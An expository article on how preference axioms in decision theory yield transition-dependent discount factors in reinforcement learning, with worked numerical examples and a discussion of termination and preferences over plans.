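# State- and Transition-Dependent Discounting from Preference Axioms

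## What is a discount factor, and what does it mean for it to vary?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A discount factor is a number that sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and most work uses the same value at every step. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.99 and 0.995 as the typical settings. Using a single value is only a convention, and the discount can instead vary from step to step, depending on where the program is and what it does there.

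The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. After each action, the agent (the program that acts) receives a reward, which is a number that can be positive or negative. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in state 65, takes action 2, receives 7 units and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and moves to state 44. The model allows the same action in the same state to have different results, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

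A transition is one such step, consisting of a state, an action and usually the next state. (Some papers define it as an observation and an action, since an agent may not see the whole state.) A trajectory is a sequence of transitions. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along a trajectory. One policy can produce many trajectories by chance, so researchers usually compare policies by their value in a state, which is the average return from following the policy from that state.

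The states, actions and probabilities describe an environment, and the reward and discount describe a task within it. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2017) insists on keeping the environment and the task separate. For example, two agents in the same office may have different tasks, one to get to the kitchen and the other to get to the conference room.

### One discount for all steps, or one for each transition

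With a constant discount γ, the return of a trajectory with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while near γ = 1 a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one. The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, three possible first actions are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 at γ = 0.9, so the second is best, but at γ = 0.2 the first is best. The ranking can also change more than once as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds this in a small forked environment, where the left branch is best for very small and very large γ and the right branch is best in between.

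Now let the discount depend on the transition, and write γ(t) for the discount that belongs to transition t. Each reward is then multiplied by the discounts of all the transitions before it:

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)γ(t₃)r(t₄) + …

White writes the return in this form, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) adopts it. If γ(t) is a constant γ, the products become powers of γ and the formula reduces to the one above.

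A made-up trajectory has four transitions with rewards 1, 2, 0 and 10. We discount these rewards first with a constant discount factor of 0.9 and then with discount factors that vary.

| Transition | Reward | Weight, constant γ = 0.9 | Weighted reward | γ(t) | Weight, varying discount | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| t₂ | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
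| t₃ | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| t₄ | 10 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Return | | | 10.09 | | | 7.3 |

A transition's discount scales every reward after that transition, but not the transition's own reward. The discount of 0.5 at t₂ therefore halves the weight of the final reward of 10 and leaves the reward at t₂ unchanged. The discount of t₄ has no effect because no reward follows it. If γ(t₂) were 0, no reward after t₂ would count and the return would be 2.8, so a discount of 0 can express termination.

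The total is often easier to calculate from the end. The last transition is worth 10. The third has reward 0 and discount factor 1, so the last two together are worth 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. From the second onwards the total is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and from the first it is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. Each of these steps has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where h is the trajectory that follows transition t and u(h) is its utility. The axiomatic papers derive this rule, called the affine recursion, from assumptions about preference.

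Varying discounts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an alternative second transition had a reward of 1 instead of 2 and a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Its return would be lower than the original's under the constant discount (9.19 against 10.09) but higher under the varying discount (10 against 7.3), because later rewards would be reduced less.

A discount can also vary with time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attaches a weight to each time step, so the reward at step k gets the same weight whatever happened before it. With transition-dependent discounts, the weight depends on the earlier transitions, so the reward at step four has a weight of 0.45 on the original trajectory and 0.81 on the alternative.

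### What the number stands for

Kaelbling and colleagues list three interpretations of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. All three lead to the same formula, so they are easy to confuse, but different evidence bears on each.

The discount can be read as an attitude to time, in which case it expresses a person's preference. Someone who is indifferent between 9 units of reward now and 10 units one step later has γ = 0.9, and no measurement of the environment could show that she is mistaken. The phrase "attitude to time" is slightly loose when the discount depends on the transition, because γ(t) then measures how much the differences between possible futures still matter after the transition t, which may have little to do with delay itself.

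A discount factor can be read as the probability that the process continues, which is a property of the process itself. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes ordinary discounting as a constant probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, with no reward on stopping, and then lets that probability depend on the state the agent arrives in. If the discounts in the table are read this way, a run has a 90% chance of continuing after t₁, a 50% chance after t₂ and a 100% chance after t₃. Then 10% of runs end with a total of 1, 45% end with 3, and 45% reach the end with 13. The average is 7.3, the same as the discounted return, although no single run has that total. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) leaves γ out of its definition of a Markov decision process because a constant discount can also be built into the chance of termination,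 by changing that chance from p to 1 − γ(1 − p). For example, with γ = 0.9, a process that has a 5% chance of stopping at each step becomes an undiscounted process with a 14.5% chance.

Other reasons for discounting are computational, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the classical ones. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the return stays finite even when the process never ends. At γ = 0.99, it cannot exceed a hundred times the largest possible reward. Discounting also makes the standard procedure for computing values a contraction, meaning each pass multiplies the largest error in the estimates by at most γ, so the procedure converges.

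A low discount can also help when data is scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek's *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that for several temporal-difference methods, which learn values by comparing successive estimates, lowering the discount is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that guards against overfitting. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore distinguishes the true discount, used to judge a policy, from a lower "guidance" discount, used to learn it from a fixed dataset. Lowering the guidance discount reduces the error from limited data but biases the policy towards the short term. The best guidance discount is lower when the dataset is small or covers the environment poorly.

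Ideally the discount comes from the task, according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), yet in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, a lower value often gives more stable results even when the objective contains no discounting. Wang and colleagues use a small network to set a discount between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state, training it to make a one-step estimate of value agree with an estimate over several steps. When they instead trained it to reduce the one-step error directly, it gave nearly the same discount in every state. The standard deviation across states was 0.0014, compared with 0.022 under the first method. These discounts reflect how value estimates spread during learning and are not derived from anyone's preferences.

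The axioms are about preferences, so they apply to the discount factor as a measure of how much someone cares about future rewards. A researcher who lowers γ from 0.999 to 0.99 because training was unstable still cares about the future as much as she did before, so a theorem about rational preference can't help decide whether the change was right.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

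The theory starts from comparisons that somebody makes, perhaps the designer of an agent. The things to compare are lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes, where an outcome is here a whole trajectory. Write A ≿ B if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms are then:

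- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p for which pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

Completeness allows indifference but rules out having no view at all. Independence was historically the contentious axiom, and Bowling and colleagues defend it with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a flip of the same coin between a banana and chocolate, since the two flips differ only in the fruit.

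Under the expected utility theorem, preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to build one when there are finitely many outcomes. They give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Each outcome in between gets utility p, where a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst is exactly as good as having that outcome for certain.

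The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If they had been 20 and 50, an outcome with utility 0.6 would have had utility 38. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a positive, so u is said to be unique up to a positive affine transformation. Ratios of utility differences are the same on every such scale. On both scales here, the difference between the worst and middle outcomes is 60% of the difference between the worst and best. It therefore makes sense to ask whether putting a transition in front of two futures halves the difference in their utilities.

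### The reward hypothesis and the papers that followed

Expected utility theory gives each trajectory a number but does not yet relate that number to the steps in the trajectory. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Without a further restriction, this follows trivially from the four axioms because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, one can always define the reward for a transition as the change in utility when that transition extends the trajectory so far. But such a reward can depend on the entire past, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The hypothesis is harder to establish, and more interesting, if the reward may depend only on the latest transition. The questions are then what preferences must be like for such a reward to exist, and whether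 the discount that goes with it must be constant.

Reinforcement learning researchers used varying discounts well before anyone in the field derived them from axioms. White traces state-based discounting to Sutton's *TD Models* (1995), which covers models that predict over several time scales at once, and to Horde, by Sutton and colleagues. In Horde, a mobile robot learned many predictions in parallel, each with its own termination function. In 2017, White made the discount depend on the transition instead of the state, for practical reasons. Economists had been deriving discounted utility from axioms since Tjalling Koopmans in 1960, though mostly for outcomes without chance. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) brought the axiomatic approach to reinforcement learning and derived a discount that depends on state and action. In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh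 obtained the corresponding result for preferences over trajectories by adding one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. In 2023, Bowling and colleagues introduced an axiom whose statement includes the discount function.

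## Why do consistent preferences over trajectories give each transition its own discount?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. It links the utility of a trajectory t·h to the utility of h, the part that follows transition t, which the original four axioms do not. Together, the five axioms imply the affine recursion u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), in which each transition has its own reward r(t) and discount γ(t).

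A made-up case shows how two transitions can have different discounts. The owner of a small business cares only about the money it brings her. She values each extra unit equally, however much she already has and however long she waits for it. If she sells half of her stake for 2 units, she receives half of whatever the business pays afterward. If it later pays 10, the whole trajectory is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 to her. If she instead keeps her stake and spends 1 unit on a repair, then with the same later payment the trajectory is worth −1 + 10 = 9.

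| What the business pays afterwards | Utility of that future alone | Utility after selling half for 2 | Utility after a repair that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Selling half the stake halves the gap between a good future and a bad one, so the sale has a discount of 0.5. The repair leaves that gap unchanged, so it has a discount of 1. The discounts differ even though the owner is equally patient throughout.

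### Memorylessness

Write τ·A for the lottery that puts the trajectory τ in front of every trajectory in lottery A. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's axiom then covers every trajectory τ that ends in some state s, and all lotteries A and B that start from s:

τ·A ≿ τ·B exactly when A ≿ B.

The owner in the example satisfies the axiom for both of her transitions because every column of the table has the same order from top to bottom.

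Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the memorylessness axiom with a small environment in which an agent reaches a middle state by one of two routes and leaves it for one of two final states. The four axioms of expected utility allow the agent to prefer one final state after the first route and the other after the second. In the middle state, the agent would then have to remember which route it took. Memorylessness rules this out, so the same final state must be better after both routes. The axiom does not determine whether the agent prefers the better route with the worse ending or the worse route with the better ending, which depends on how much each part of the trajectory matters.

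The argument for the axiom is an analogy with Markov processes. In a Markov process, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But a person can accept that the environment works this way without accepting that their preferences do. Someone may want rice today just because they had pasta yesterday, even if yesterday's dinner has no effect on what the kitchen can make.

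Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with this structure, taken from earlier work by David Abel and others. An agent passes through two states that offer the same two actions, and its designer wants it to take a different action in each. The better action in the second state is therefore whichever one the agent did not take in the first. Changing the first action reverses the ranking of the same two futures, so memorylessness fails. The usual remedy, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also suggest, is to put more of the past into the state. If the state records the first action, the comparisons made after different first actions no longer concern the same futures.

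*An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) traces a condition similar to memorylessness back to Koopmans. Under his condition, the ranking of two reward streams should stay the same when both are delayed by one period and given the same first-period reward. This compares only streams without uncertainty, so on its own it would show only that u(t·h) increases with u(h), possibly along a curve. Memorylessness also applies to lotteries, which makes the relationship a straight line.

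### The proof

Take any utility function u that expected utility theory supplies, and add a constant so that the empty trajectory ε, in which nothing further happens, has utility 0. The only freedom left is the choice of scale. Now fix a transition t and pick two futures of unequal value, a good one g and a bad one b. Let h be any future that is no better than g and no worse than b. Then some gamble between g and b is exactly as good as h. Writing ∼ for "exactly as good as",

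h ∼ pg + (1 − p)b, where p = [u(h) − u(b)] / [u(g) − u(b)].

Put t in front of both sides. A gamble that comes after t is the same thing as a gamble between two trajectories that each begin with t. Memorylessness preserves the indifference, so

t·h ∼ p(t·g) + (1 − p)(t·b).

The probability p is the same as before. In utilities, this becomes

u(t·h) = u(t·b) + p[u(t·g) − u(t·b)].

Substituting the formula for p gives

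u(t·h) = u(t·b) + γ(t)[u(h) − u(b)], where γ(t) = [u(t·g) − u(t·b)] / [u(g) − u(b)].

So u(t·h) is a straight-line function of u(h) with slope γ(t). The slope is positive because memorylessness keeps t·g better than t·b. If h is better than g, then g lies between h and b, and the same argument with g and h exchanged puts t·h on the same line. A future worse than b works similarly. To find the intercept, let h be the empty trajectory, whose utility is 0. The intercept is then the utility of t on its own, and calling it r(t) gives

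u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

In the table, the future that pays 4 lies 40% of the way from the worst future to the best. After the sale, it must still lie 40% of the way from 2 to 7, which is 4. After the repair, it lies 40% of the way from −1 to 9, which is 3.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive the same line in one step from the uniqueness part of the expected utility theorem. As functions of h, the future that follows t, u(t·h) and u(h) represent the same preferences over lotteries, so they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Bowling and colleagues prove this uniqueness separately, using the best and worst outcomes as reference points. A best outcome need not exist when trajectories can be arbitrarily long. For example, with a reward of 1 at every step and no discounting, a longer trajectory is always better. But any two futures of unequal value can be used as the reference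 points instead.

On longer trajectories, the order of the transitions matters. If the owner sells half her stake, then repairs the business, and the business then pays 10, the total is 2 + 0.5 × (−1 + 10) = 6.5. If she repairs the business before selling, the total is −1 + (2 + 0.5 × 10) = 6. The first total is higher because the buyer pays half of the repair bill.

### Why the slopes need not be equal

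Memorylessness applies only to comparisons between futures that follow the same transition t, such as t·A and t·B. The proof therefore treats each transition separately and gives each one its own slope and intercept.

The converse of the theorem shows that the slopes need not be equal. Given any reward and any positive discount for each transition, however unequal the discounts, we can define u by the recursion, averaging over the outcomes of a lottery. The resulting preferences satisfy the four axioms because they maximise expected utility. They also satisfy memorylessness, because putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies both utilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which preserves their order. Every assignment of positive discounts therefore comes from preferences that satisfy all five axioms, so a constant discount requires a further assumption.

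*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies one assumption that is enough, which is easiest to state after Bowling and colleagues' axiom below. In the 2022 paper, additivity, a stronger condition related to memorylessness, forces every discount to equal 1.

### What the theorem fixes and what it leaves free

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's Theorem 4.2 covers finite trajectories in an environment with countably many states and actions. Preferences over lotteries of these trajectories satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if some reward r(t) and positive multiplier (their m(t)) represent them through the recursion. The environment's probabilities matter only for determining which trajectories can occur. An earlier theorem by Pitis gives a similar recursion for plans, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restates that theorem with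 a discount for each state and action.

The recursion describes preferences with far fewer numbers than plain expected utility. If there are ten transitions and each can follow any of the ten, there are 100,000 trajectories of length five. Expected utility alone may need a separate number for each trajectory, while the recursion needs only ten rewards and ten discounts, which also cover trajectories of every other length.

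The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since the numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent. The discounts don't depend on the scale, because each is a ratio of two utility differences. If the owner measured all her utilities in units a third as large, the reward for the sale would be 6 instead of 2, but the discount would still be 0.5.

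The discount γ(t) is unique unless everything that can follow t is exactly as good as nothing. In that case, u(h) is 0 for every h that can follow t, so γ(t)u(h) is also 0 and any discount fits. This exception will matter for termination.

Setting u(ε) to 0 also relies on the small assumption that stopping at once is equally good in every state. Each state has its own empty trajectory, which starts and ends there, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat all of these as a single outcome. Without that convention, each intercept would also have to include the difference in value between stopping in one state and stopping in another.

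Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an environment with a reward and a multiplier for each transition an Affine-Reward MDP. Setting every multiplier to 1 gives what they call an ordinary Markov decision process. They then show in Proposition 4.3 that an Affine-Reward MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined value. Suppose the agent has reached a state by trajectory τ and is considering a future τ′. The total is u(τ) + m(τ)u(τ′), where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers along τ. The agent can no longer change u(τ), and multiplying by a positive m(τ) does not change which future is best on average. So the best policy from that state is the same whatever came before, even though the past determines how much the choice is worth.

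### The same recursion from preference differences

Bowling and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the environment. Their transitions are pairs of an observation and an action. Any transition can follow any other in the trajectories they compare, and the preferences do not refer to a particular environment. Bowling and colleagues also replace memorylessness with an axiom about how much better one lottery is than another.

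Preferences seem at first to contain only an order and no amounts, but lotteries make it possible to express amounts. Suppose someone wants to state that A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. In utilities,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Moving the negative terms across and halving gives ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C). Each side is the expected utility of a coin flip, so the statement is equivalent to

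½A + ½D ∼ ½B + ½C.

The last line contains no utilities, so a choice between two coin flips is enough to test it. Now suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D. The same algebra gives unequal weights:

1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ∼ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C.

To get their axiom, Bowling and colleagues compare the difference between t·A and t·B with the difference between A and B. Temporal γ-Indifference makes the first difference γ(t) times the second. For all lotteries A and B and every transition t,

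w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ∼ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A,

where the weight w is 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1.

When γ(t) = 1, the weights are equal, so each of the two futures has probability one half and it does not matter which one follows t. Bowling and colleagues describe this as indifference to which future is delayed, even if one is much better than the other.

### A worked indifference

For the sale of half the business, γ(t) = 0.5 and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Let A be the future in which the business pays 10 and B the future in which it pays nothing. The owner chooses between two gambles:

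- With probability 2/3 she sells half her stake and the business pays 10. Otherwise she keeps her whole stake and it pays nothing.
- With probability 2/3 she sells half her stake and the business pays nothing. Otherwise she keeps her whole stake and it pays 10.

The first gamble is worth 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0 = 14/3. The second is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 14/3, so she is indifferent between them, as the axiom requires.

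An observer who does not know her utilities can run the calculation backwards. Suppose the owner is indifferent when the weights are w and 1 − w. Then

w[u(t·A) − u(t·B)] = (1 − w)[u(A) − u(B)],

and dividing gives γ(t) = (1 − w)/w. With w = 2/3 this is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. The observer does not need to know the sale price, because the sale has the same probability in both gambles and its price cancels.

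If the transition were the repair, the same weights would make her strictly prefer the first gamble, worth 2/3 × 9 = 6, to the second, worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 10 = 8/3. She would be indifferent with equal weights, which make both gambles worth 4.5, so the repair has a discount of 1.

One indifference fixes the discount only if A and B differ in value and the axiom holds. The axiom requires the same weights to work for every pair of futures. For example, if the payment is 4 instead of 10, the two gambles about the sale are worth 2/3 × 4 = 8/3 and 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4 = 8/3, so the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 still make them equal. If another pair needed different weights, no single γ(t) would describe the sale.

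### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, the Markov Reward Theorem, has the same form as Theorem 4.2. Preferences satisfy Temporal γ-Indifference and the four axioms of expected utility if and only if they can be represented by a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ, with u(ε) = 0, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) and every γ(t) between 0 and 1. The reward is again unique up to a positive scale factor, and the discount is the γ for which Temporal γ-Indifference holds.

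The proof takes a few lines. Choose u so that u(ε) = 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Apply the axiom with A = h and B = ε. In utilities it becomes

1/(1 + γ(t)) u(t·h) + 0 = 1/(1 + γ(t)) r(t) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) u(h).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the recursion. For the converse, the recursion makes u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equal to r(t) whatever h is. It therefore has the same value for any two futures h₁ and h₂, and so

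u(t·h₁) + γ(t)u(h₂) = u(t·h₂) + γ(t)u(h₁).

Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns both sides into expected utilities of lotteries, and the resulting indifference is the axiom.

This proof is shorter than the one from memorylessness because Temporal γ-Indifference already contains the proportionality. Memorylessness concerns only the order of futures, so the constant slope must be derived. That makes memorylessness more persuasive to someone who doubts that transition-dependent discounting is reasonable, since she can consider whether the past should affect her ranking without thinking about discounts. The indifference axiom is more useful for classifying objectives, because one can restrict γ and immediately see what the preferences must be like.

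A constant discount is one such restriction. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava and colleagues replace the function γ(t) in the axiom with a single number γ and obtain the recursion with γ as the discount at every step. For the owner, this assumption means that the weights that make her indifferent when the transition is a sale must also make her indifferent when it is a repair. Her preferences are still consistent if the weights differ.

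Theorem 4.1 concerns lotteries over finite trajectories, but a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, for every trajectory length beyond some point, its lottery over trajectories of that length is at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho call this a natural view but only one of several, since it lets the ranking switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. The assumption affects how policies are compared over an infinite future, but not the derivation of γ(t), which needs only finite trajectories.

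### The upper limit of 1 is an assumption

In Theorem 4.1, γ lies between 0 and 1 because Bowling and colleagues define it with that range before they state the Temporal γ-Indifference axiom. The proof only requires 1 + γ(t) to be positive, so the same algebra would work for values above 1.

Memorylessness also sets no upper limit on the discount. Suppose the owner can double her stake for 3 units. A future payment of 10 is then worth −3 + 2 × 10 = 17, a payment of 4 is worth 5 and a payment of 0 is worth −3. The order has not changed, so these preferences satisfy memorylessness, with a discount of 2. The owner is indifferent between two gambles that each include the purchase with probability 1/3. The first puts the purchase before the payment of 10 and otherwise pays 0, so it is worth 1/3 × 17 + 2/3 × 0 = 17/3. The second puts the purchase before the payment of 0 and otherwise pays 10, so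 it is worth 1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 10 = 17/3. These preferences are consistent, and Theorem 4.1 excludes them only because its axiom includes the limit.

The preferences do set a lower limit on the discount. A negative discount would reverse the order of futures, which memorylessness forbids. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) therefore allows the discount for a state and action to be any positive number, however large. An upper limit of 1 may still be sensible when trajectories go on forever, but the reason would concern whether the total converges.

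### A discount of 0 conflicts with strict memorylessness

Suppose the owner sells her whole stake for 3 units. The trajectory is then worth 3 to her whatever the business pays afterwards, so r(t) = 3 and γ(t) = 0. In reinforcement learning terms, the transition is a termination.

Before the sale, she preferred A, the future that pays 10, to B, the future that pays nothing. After the sale, t·B is exactly as good as t·A. So t·B ≿ t·A is true while B ≿ A is false, which contradicts the "exactly when" form of memorylessness. It is still true that if A ≿ B, then t·A ≿ t·B, because the sale makes her indifferent but does not reverse her preference.

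Temporal γ-Indifference allows γ(t) = 0. The weights are then 1 and 0, and the axiom reduces to t·A ∼ t·B, which is true of the sale. Theorem 4.1 therefore covers termination. Theorem 4.2 requires positive multipliers, and its converse relies on this because only a positive factor preserves strict preferences.

Bowling and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 relates the two axioms, but its statement is wrong when γ(t) = 0. According to the theorem, preferences satisfy the four axioms and Temporal γ-Indifference, with γ(t) ≥ 0, if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness. The sale of the whole stake is a counterexample because it meets the first set of conditions but violates memorylessness. The proof misses this case because it starts by assuming γ(t) > 0. In the opposite direction, the uniqueness lemma gives a strictly positive slope. Both directions therefore hold for positive discounts,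 and the theorem is correct if γ(t) ≥ 0 is changed to γ(t) > 0. Theorem 4.1 does not depend on Theorem 6.1 and needs no change.

The conflict depends on how one describes the end of a task. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's setting, the axiom compares only futures that start in the state to which t leads. If selling the whole stake leads to an end state where every future is exactly as good as nothing, the sale has no strict preferences to erase. Strict memorylessness then holds, and this is the exceptional case in which the discount can be any number. The conflict appears when the futures after a termination still differ in value on their own. This happens in Bowling and colleagues' setting, where any trajectory can follow any transition, and when an agent finishes one episode and returns to the usual starting state.

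### A one-way axiom admits termination

The simplest repair is to keep only the half of memorylessness that a termination satisfies. For every transition t and all lotteries A and B that can follow it,

if A ≿ B, then t·A ≿ t·B.

The earlier proof still works. Its main step used memorylessness to put t in front of both sides of the indifference h ∼ pg + (1 − p)b. An indifference is two weak preferences, one in each direction, so applying the one-way axiom to both gives the same result. The only change is that the slope is at least 0 instead of strictly positive, because g is better than b and the one-way axiom therefore makes t·g at least as good as t·b. Conversely, any recursion with nonnegative discounts satisfies the one-way axiom, since multiplying by a nonnegative number never reverses an order. The one-way axiom is therefore the right counterpart of Temporal γ-Indifference when γ(t)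 may be any nonnegative number.

One-way axioms like this are common in the theory of choice over time. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states dynamic consistency, a related axiom about plans, in one direction. If two plans begin in the same way, and the first plan's continuation is at least as good as the second's in every state that may come next, then the first plan is at least as good now. Here too, applying the axiom twice, once with the plans swapped, gives the version for indifference.

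Shakerinava and colleagues repair the axiom differently in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where events correspond to transitions. They require that, for each event, either the strict form of memorylessness holds or all futures after the event are equally good. They call an event terminal if all futures after it are equally good, and their proof gives a multiplier of 0 to exactly those events. When preferences satisfy all four axioms of expected utility, this rule and the one-way axiom allow the same preferences, because the one-way axiom makes each multiplier either positive, in which case strict memorylessness holds, or 0, in which case the event is terminal.

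The two repairs differ if we drop continuity, as Shakerinava and colleagues do. Utilities can then be lists of numbers in order of priority, such as safety first and speed second, and the discount becomes a matrix. A transition could preserve differences in safety but erase all differences in speed. The one-way axiom permits such a transition, but the rule in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* excludes it because the transition erases only some of the differences in value between futures.

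## Does the result change if preferences are over plans instead of trajectories?

Preferences over plans lead to the same affine recursion, but the discount can then depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. Pitis proved this, and used plans because he doubted that preferences over trajectories have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

### The trouble with trajectories and policies

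Suppose a climber crosses a snow bridge instead of taking a slower, safer route to the hut, and the bridge holds. Whether the crossing was reckless depends partly on whether she had a good plan for climbing out if the bridge collapsed. The trajectory is the same either way, because it contains only what happened.

Pitis objects to ranking trajectories because chance has already settled every risk in them. To take those risks into account, someone must guess how the agent would have behaved in situations that didn't occur. It is also unclear whether to judge the actions or the outcome. Someone may prefer the crossing when she thinks about the outcome and the detour when she thinks about the risk. These preferences violate asymmetry, which forbids strictly preferring each of two things to the other.

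In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis also doubts the independence axiom, because people often judge a trajectory by what might have happened instead. For example, losing a bet may feel worse to someone who had a 99% chance of winning than to someone who had a 1% chance. The value of the losing trajectory then depends on the lottery that produced it, which expected utility theory does not allow.

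Policies can't be ranked on their own, because which one is better can depend on where the agent is. For example, if an environment has a northern and a southern region with no path between them, one policy may do better than another in the north but worse in the south.

Pitis therefore ranks prospects. A prospect (s, Π) consists of a starting state s and a policy Π, which may depend on the time and on everything that has happened so far. The prospect represents the whole branching process that follows, before any chance event is resolved. The climber's prospect includes the possible collapse and what she would do after it.

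### Making the past irrelevant

A person may rank the policies available in a state differently depending on which trajectory led there. Pitis's Markov preference assumption rules this out by requiring that the ranking of prospects not depend on the time or the trajectory so far. Together, Markov preference and dynamic consistency, described below, replace the memorylessness assumption used for trajectories.

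Pitis gives several reasons to accept the assumption. It holds trivially if the preferences concern only the first moment, and the usual objectives of a Markov decision process imply it. Many programs also satisfy it by design, including DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games and has no memory beyond its current input.

Where the assumption fails, one can restore it by splitting each state into "internal states". Two trajectories so far that end in the same state share an internal state if they lead to the same ranking of all policies from there on. For example, someone who wants rice after pasta and pasta after rice has at least two internal states for her kitchen, one for when her previous dinner was pasta and one for when it was rice. A later version of DQN does something similar by adding a recurrent connection, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

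A small environment may need infinitely many internal states. Pitis warns that there may even be uncountably many when the original state set is finite. That can happen only if there are uncountably many actions, because otherwise there are only countably many finite trajectories.

### Three axioms about plans

Pitis assumes the four axioms of expected utility for lotteries over prospects and adds three more. Here aΠ is the plan of taking action a now and following policy Π afterwards, T(s, a) is the distribution over next states after taking a in s, and ≻ means "strictly better than".

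- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same process from s, with the same probabilities for everything that can happen, the agent is indifferent between them in s.
- Dynamic consistency: (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) exactly when (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).
- Horizon continuity: the utility of following Π for n steps and Ω afterwards approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

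Under the irrelevance axiom, the only part of a plan that doesn't matter is what the agent would do in situations that cannot arise. The climber's plan for a collapse still matters, because the bridge might collapse. The axiom excludes another case from David Abel and others. In that case, two policies take the same action in the starting state and differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, yet the designer accepts just one. Bowling and colleagues discuss this case and exclude it too, because they compare policies by their trajectories. In his 2023 paper, Pitis defines a prospect as the process itself, so he no longer needs a separate axiom.

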